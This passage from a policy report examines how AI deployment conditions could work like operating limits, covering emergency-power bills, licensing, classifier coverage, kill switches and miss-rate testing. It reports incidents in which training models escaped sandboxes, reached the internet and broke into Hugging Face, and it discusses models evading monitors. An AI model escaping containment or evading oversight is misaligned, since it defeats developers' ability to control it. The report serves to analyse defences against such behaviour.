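The two sides also disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Anthropic had examined a demonstration of the alleged jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and said it revealed only minor weaknesses, comparable to those in other widely available systems. Testing the models could not settle the dispute because there was no agreed standard for how well a safeguard must resist such attacks.

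CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

### Emergency powers before Congress

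Several proposals would give the federal government a clearer power to stop a model. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan House group proposed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to "suspend or restrict" a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The word "restrict" might let the Secretary impose conditions, such as limiting a model to vetted users, without shutting it down.

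Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would grant a narrower power. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk, on roughly the scale of California's definition, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any such risk to the department. The developer could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

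Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) advises companies in several states to watch this closely. If the bill replaced California's duty to comply with a published framework, it could remove one of the few binding conditions that developers now face.

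Senate negotiators have discussed an approach closer to a safety case, in which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

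Safety cases commonly assume that a developer can shut down its system. The AI Kill Switch Act would make this a duty by requiring companies to keep the technical ability to do so. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer that had published a model's weights could hardly keep the ability to shut it down.

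Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with President Trump still in office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

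### A classifier that is off for a month

In this hypothetical case, a developer's safety argument depends on a classifier reading every request. A faulty setting turns the classifier off for one group of users for a month, and nobody is hurt. The table shows how each law or proposal would apply to the lapse, as far as can be determined from the published accounts.

| Law or proposal | Is the lapse itself a breach? | What could follow |
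|---|---|---|
| EU duty to follow instructions | No, because customers don't control the classifier | Nothing for customers |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Possibly, if the developer failed to reduce a systemic risk adequately; under the Code it may also have to update its report | A request from the Commission, or a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if a large developer's framework promised that the classifier would run | Up to $1 million per violation |
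| White House commitment | Not in law | Criticism, or questions from an auditor |
| FRONTIER Act emergency power | No | An order, if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft suspension power | No | A suspension, if a judge finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds |

The emergency powers would probably not help in this case, because the developer could have switched the classifier back on before anyone discovered the lapse, and the government would then have no imminent risk to cite. These powers are suited to ongoing dangers, such as a model that is already attacking power stations. California's law is more useful when an assumption has failed without anyone noticing, provided that the developer made a specific promise.

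### The case for licensing a frontier model

If models needed a licence, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing one, and the regulator could make the classifier a condition of the licence. The regulator could then act on the lapse without proving that anyone was in danger, as the FAA could when it accused SpaceX of using an unapproved control room.

China requires companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. But these rules largely concern the content a service may generate, and do much less to ensure that the assumptions in a safety case about catastrophic risk remain true.

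In the United States, Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework later that year. The Common Dreams article argues for licensing on the grounds that insurance and damages can pay for an explosion at a chemical plant, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed much of society. If that is right, a penalty afterwards is a poor deterrent, and the government has to check the developer's precautions beforehand.

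Opponents can point to June, when an administration already in dispute with Anthropic over its Pentagon work imposed the export order. An agency with the power to license models could use it against a company that had annoyed the president and present its reasons as technical. Requiring published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. Anthropic's draft goes further by leaving the decision to a judge, but a judge is badly placed to oversee dozens of technical conditions from week to week.

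Regulators also know much less about AI models than about reactors. Nobody has agreed on how much traffic a monitor must read, and a figure that looks cautious this year may be useless for next year's model. Developers adjust their safeguards often, so a regulator that insisted on approving every change could face too many amendments to review, as the NRC did. It could avoid some of this work by licensing only a handful of models and requiring approval only for changes to the conditions that the safety argument depends on most.

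A national licence would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a comparable model's weights. It could still prevent harm from the licensed models, including any with dangerous capabilities that no other developer has matched yet. As rivals caught up, the conditions would protect the public less but cost the licensed developers just as much, so the regulator would have to review them more often than every ten years, the interval for nuclear plant safety reviews.

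## Whether AI deployment conditions can work like operating limits

A licence, contract or law can bind somebody to a condition, but the condition may still do nothing for safety. People who propose operating limits for AI models are reasoning by analogy with reactors and aircraft, and the analogy relies on six premises:

1. Analysts can list the assumptions that matter to the safety argument.
2. They can state each assumption as something an inspector can check.
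3. A named party controls whether it stays true.
4. Somebody notices a breach before it causes serious harm.
5. There is a safer state, and the system can reach it in time.
6. Breaking the condition costs that party more than it gains.

If all six premises hold for an assumption, a rule can support a model's safety argument much as a temperature limit supports a reactor's. If even one is false, the rule fails. The herbicide label failed because farmers couldn't control the weather and fines did little to deter them. In Wales, the signallers' check failed because they couldn't see the breach on their screen.

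How well the premises hold depends on how the developer deploys the model. The developer may serve it from its own computers, let another company build it into a product, release the weights for anyone to download, or use it internally.

### Listing assumptions and making them checkable

Developers have been slow to list the assumptions behind their safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because the developer acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't specify them. The evaluation suggests that a list for automated monitoring might include the assumptions that testers are skilled, that the model's written reasoning faithfully reflects its thinking, and that the model and its monitor do not collude.

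Assumptions are easier to list for a single use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for RobotCorp, an example company that has configured an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The case lists what RobotCorp relies on but doesn't vouch for, including the underlying agent as supplied, the internet and the law. An entry as broad as "the internet" can't become a rule, but an analyst can use it as a starting point for finding narrower assumptions.

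Nobody can show that such a list is complete. After Anthropic found that its classifiers had not covered contractors' traffic, it acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to Webull. Nuclear analysts can't prove completeness either, though they have decades of operating experience to learn from.

Some assumptions are easy to check once they are written down. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal data sources. An inspector could compare each part of that claim with logs and account lists. The assumption that a model isn't hiding a dangerous ability can't be checked this way and has to rest on evidence, so the developer should keep its rules for access, tools, screening and response times in place.

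### A model served by its developer

The developer of a hosted AI model controls who has an account, which classifiers run and how much traffic is monitored. It can also move to a safer state by sending requests to a less capable model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier flags a request, the service sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker. If the classifier failed, a developer could presumably send all its traffic to the less capable model.

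Noticing the breakdown is harder than responding to it. A computer can easily count how many requests a classifier has read, yet Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap on its feedback platforms. The premise that a breakdown can be detected can therefore hold in this case, but only if the developer builds a check that keeps working when the classifier fails.

The incentives are weak too. Suppose a developer discovers that its classifier has stopped working, and that withdrawing the model for a ten-day repair would cost $10 million in sales. If the maximum penalty is a single $1 million fine and the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected penalty for staying online is $100,000. The penalty alone would not persuade the developer to withdraw the model, though ethical concerns or the risk to its reputation might.

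### A model inside another company's product

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components. The developer controls the model, and a deployer usually controls the other components, so each may assume that the other has covered a danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds limited guidance on where to draw the boundary when a system contains parts from several vendors. A contract can assign each assumption to one side, but only after somebody has identified it.

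Detection is improving. On 23 November Anthropic opened a trial of a service that looks for signs of misuse across many requests, such as an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer keeps the transcripts, and its security team reviews any the service flags, then reports back. Anthropic receives only data about the alerts, such as the category of harm and the status of the case.

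This lets the developer learn something about what happens inside a customer's business without making the customer reveal its secrets. It should work well when an intruder or a rogue employee is responsible for the misuse, because the customer wants to catch both. It would work badly if the customer's managers were responsible, since they would also control the review.

The safer state depends on the product. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows deployers what their software receives when a classifier blocks a request, and recommends letting Anthropic's servers switch to an older model. That suits a chatbot, but if a block stops an agent halfway through moving a clinic's appointments from one database to another, some patients may be in both databases and some in neither. The clinic then needs a way to undo the half-finished job, which only the clinic or its software supplier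 can provide.

Losing access to the model is a severe penalty for a small company whose product depends on it, but the threat is weaker against a customer that brings in a large share of the developer's revenue.

### Released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the last four premises mostly fail, because nobody knows who all the users are and the developer can't watch them, switch them to a safer model or, in most cases, penalise them.

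Hosting companies are a partial exception. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rely on a company to run the model for them. A rule could require these companies to screen requests. That would protect against casual misuse, but an attacker could choose a host in another country or rent servers and run the model themselves.

### A model used inside the developer's company

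OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a fast response, and it concerns research inside the company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains how it works:

1. A researcher registers each job and receives an identifier. A job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
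2. Whenever the job asks the model for output, the engine running the model checks that the identifier is still authorised.
3. If a person or a monitor has revoked the authorisation, the engine refuses.

The research program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. Output also stops if Control Room goes down. A broken stop system therefore leads to a safe state, whereas Anthropic's broken setting let the traffic through.

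Time limits also apply before the stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This procedure comes close to a nuclear action statement and allows about an hour in total.

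Whether an hour is short enough depends on how fast the harm develops. OpenAI replayed its record of the July attack on Hugging Face with the new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a live incident in September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

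The September result is the better evidence because OpenAI built the new monitoring after studying the July attack. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and CIOL notes that the company has published no independent measurements and no figures for how often it has stopped a job or how many alerts were false.

Outside pressure is weakest for internal models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, but internal ones only "in some cases". OpenAI still stopped training its most capable models after the September incident and resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It accepted this delay although no regulator had required it, but a company facing closer competition might not.

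| Premise | Served by the developer | In a deployer's product | Released weights | Used inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts can list the assumptions | Partly; they may miss a route to the model | Partly; two companies each hold half the list | Partly; the list must allow for any use | Partly; staff keep finding new uses |
| An inspector can check them | Yes for access and screening | Yes for tools and access, harder for human review | Rarely; there are no central logs | Yes for access, tools and monitoring |
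| A named party controls them | Yes | Split between two parties | No, except where a host runs the model | Yes |
| Somebody notices a breach in time | Possible, but not reliable so far | Partly, with the customer's help | No | Yes in OpenAI's September incident |
| A safer state is within reach | Yes, a less capable model | Depends on the product | No | Yes, stopping the job |
| A breach costs more than it gains | Doubtful | Often for small customers, doubtful for large ones | No | Doubtful without an outside authority |

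### "A general-purpose model has no fixed envelope"

Unlike a reactor, a language model can be used for many unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry and running a payroll. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this range of applications makes the risk of general models "intractable" to evaluate without a defined set of operating conditions. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. She proposes a separate operational design domain and risk assessment for each intended use.

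*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. For many safety-critical jobs, it recommends simpler models that engineers can analyse.

The best reply is to limit what the model can reach rather than list everything people might do with it. A bridge's weight limit works whether a lorry carries milk or gravel. Similarly, an agent with no network connection can't send a company's files to a stranger, whatever its task. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* takes this approach, with claims that hold only within stated limits on users, data sources and tools. It also describes claims that require the system to halt, do less or hand over to a person when it leaves the conditions its developers have validated.

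This reply works for dangers that can arise only through a few routes, such as network access or a request for help with a weapon. It works poorly for a model that gives a patient the wrong dose, because the harm comes from an ordinary answer to an ordinary question. Khlaaf is right about those cases, and the hospital needs its own assessment. A developer's argument about catastrophic risk can depend on fewer limits if the developer has found all the routes.

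### "The developer marks its own work"

At present the developer writes the conditions and decides whether it has kept them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains about Anthropic's policy: "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that, between its February and August reports, the company also revised two of the thresholds it measures itself against, one for AI that automates research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

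OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post from November 2026, is looser and says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the internal group.

British nuclear licensees write their own operating rules, but they answer to ONR, the nuclear regulator. The problem for AI developers is that they have no equivalent judge, not that they write their own conditions. Outsiders can do the judging. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that this section of the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But METR couldn't require Anthropic to act on that conclusion.

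Some developers say they want such a judge. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Supporting rules in general commits a company to little, so a better test will be whether OpenAI supports a rule that would delay one of its own releases.

A related complaint is that rules cannot make a careless company careful. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and argued that the companies' culture matters more than specific rules or new laws. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that determined people can get around any rule. They are probably right that culture decides whether an engineer reports a strange log entry. But an automated check that compares two numbers every five minutes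 depends much less on that engineer, which is a reason to write rules that a machine can check.

### "The model may break the condition itself"

A capable model may try many routes around its operating limits and use whichever is open, whereas a reactor doesn't look for gaps in its limits. In September, OpenAI's model found a misconfigured part of the network and used it to get out.

An operating condition can bind the developer and treat the model as the hazard. If the rule is that no training job may reach the internet, the developer is in breach whenever one does, whether a technician made a mistake or the model found a way past the barriers. OpenAI says the July attack showed that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models attack the barriers.

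Enforcement should also work without the model's cooperation. Control Room partly meets this test, because a model can't take another step unless the engine produces its next output. It would not stop a copy running on another engine, so OpenAI keeps checking for models that run outside the system, The Insider reports.

For long internal tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the model continue. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But a user who wants the job finished is a poor judge of whether an alarm is false, so someone with no stake in the task should decide how to respond to serious alerts.

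This reply is weakest when a model can act harmfully while appearing to do its job. The developer would not know about the breach, so the deadlines would never start. Operating conditions can limit the damage such a model does, but they can't replace evidence about the model itself.

### "Rules can't keep up with releases"

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Risk reports go out of date even faster. Anthropic's August report covers events only up to 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes. thezvi thinks a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now "quite a while".

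OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of AI capability (post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

A rule can avoid some of this delay if it is triggered by an event rather than a date. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. If the reviewers are slow, the release waits for them. The company's half-hour rule for alerts applies to training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it covers later and stronger models without an amendment. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools.

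It also helps to separate the duty from the details. A law could require a classifier from an approved list to read every answer, and let the regulator change the list within days. None of this helps with a danger nobody has thought of, so the developer also needs an early expiry date on the whole safety case.

### Writing one condition in full

A hypothetical developer serves a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model answers 10 million requests a day, and its safety argument assumes that "all traffic to the model is screened".

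That wording is too vague to be a limit. "All traffic" might leave out contractors, and "screened" might mean that a classifier reads the answer an hour after the user does. The sentence also doesn't mention how good the classifier is. The developer therefore writes two limits:

- **Coverage.** An approved classifier must pass every answer before it leaves the developer's servers. This applies to customers, contractors, staff and resellers, with an exception for one named test environment that outsiders can't reach.
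- **Miss rate.** The classifier must let through fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, as shown at 95 per cent confidence by its latest test.

The developer is the party bound by both. It names a head of safeguards who can order the fallback without asking the sales team.

To check coverage, the servers that run the model count the answers they send. A separate program with its own data counts the classifier's verdicts, and the developer compares the totals for each route every five minutes. A gap the size of Anthropic's, which averaged roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, would appear in the first full count as about 1,400 missing verdicts.

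The totals could match even if a faulty classifier were passing everything, so the developer also tests every route once an hour by sending a request that the classifier should block.

The action statement says what happens next:

| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The backup classifier is down, but every answer still gets a verdict | Repair the backup | 24 hours |
| On any route, answers outnumber verdicts or a test request gets through | Move that route to a less capable model | 5 minutes, automatically |
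| Two or more routes have the fault, or staff can't find its cause within an hour | Move every route to the less capable model | 15 minutes |
| The classifier fails its miss-rate test | Block the kind of request it missed, then pass a new test | 24 hours to block, 7 days to pass |
| The developer misses one of these deadlines | Move every route to the less capable model | 5 minutes |

If the classifier stops just after a count, the fault can last about ten minutes, long enough for some 70,000 answers to go out unscreened. A fault that only the hourly test reveals can last just over an hour. Either delay may be tolerable for biological weapons if a user would need weeks with the model to get real help. The rule is then stricter than the assumption behind it, like the limit of one canister in a glovebox that can safely hold four. For cyberattacks, where one answer might be enough, the developer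 would do better to build the servers so that they can't release an answer without the classifier's verdict.

The developer cannot recall answers it has already sent, so it must also run the classifier over the unscreened ones within a day and investigate any account the classifier flags. The more capable model returns to a route only after the counts have matched and test requests have been blocked for an hour, and someone outside the product team has signed off.

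If unscreened answers reached anyone outside the company, the developer must tell the regulator within 24 hours. The report gives the routes, the duration, the number of answers and the results of the second screening as soon as they are known. The developer reports a failed backup in a quarterly summary, so that minor faults don't distract the regulator from serious ones. Concealing a gap carries a much larger penalty than having one, because otherwise the developer could gain by keeping quiet.

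The developer needs to plan the fallback as carefully as the limit. The less capable model must be safe without the classifier, because it takes over when the classifier fails. The developer must also keep enough computers ready for that model to handle all 10 million daily requests, and must rehearse the switch.

Customers also have to know when a developer limits a model's help or substitutes a weaker model. Anthropic had planned for Fable to give users less effective help with developing frontier models without telling them. Willison records that, after an outcry, the company agreed to make the safeguard visible and to send those requests to Opus 4.8. A hospital that checks its software against one model could be in danger if the developer substituted a weaker one without notice.

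### What 3,000 clean tests show

To test the miss rate, the developer sends 3,000 dangerous requests, and the classifier stops every one. That doesn't prove a miss rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 per cent and n is 3,000, the chance of a clean result is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A classifier with a higher miss rate would produce a clean result even less often. In this sense, the test puts the miss rate below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

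No failures in n trials gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because none of their own patients has had a disaster yet. A single failure would raise the number of tests a developer needs to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,740. The developer should fix the number of tests in advance so that it can't keep testing until the figures look good.

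Even a true rate of 0.1 per cent lets ten requests through if people send 10,000 dangerous ones.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and have a constant chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule states. If the developer writes 30 requests and rewords each one 100 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, in which case the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent.

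The tests must also resemble real misuse. Suppose 95 per cent of real attempts are crude, and the classifier stops all of them. The other 5 per cent use a new disguise, and the classifier misses 40 per cent of those. The true miss rate is 2 per cent. If the developer tests only crude requests, it will find no misses and claim a miss rate one-twentieth of the real one.

Real attackers also change their methods when one fails. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophisticated groups continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them. No small team can reproduce that effort, as *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued about tests of a model's dangerous abilities. Developers therefore have to assume that others will go further than their testers did.

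Anthropic argued in a November paper that single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A realistic test might therefore be a whole conversation, or a week of activity by several accounts working together. The developer would need 3,000 such tests to support the same statistical claim, and they would cost far more than 3,000 single prompts.

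A second detector running on real traffic can find kinds of misuse that the testers didn't imagine. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The paper reports that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

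These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both classifiers miss. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* also notes that the method flags conversations without blocking them. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags, so staff would have to start with the highest-priority ones.

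The hypothetical developer could add each confirmed miss from such a detector to its next test. It should also treat a confirmed miss as a failed test under the action statement, even if it found no misses in the last 3,000 requests.
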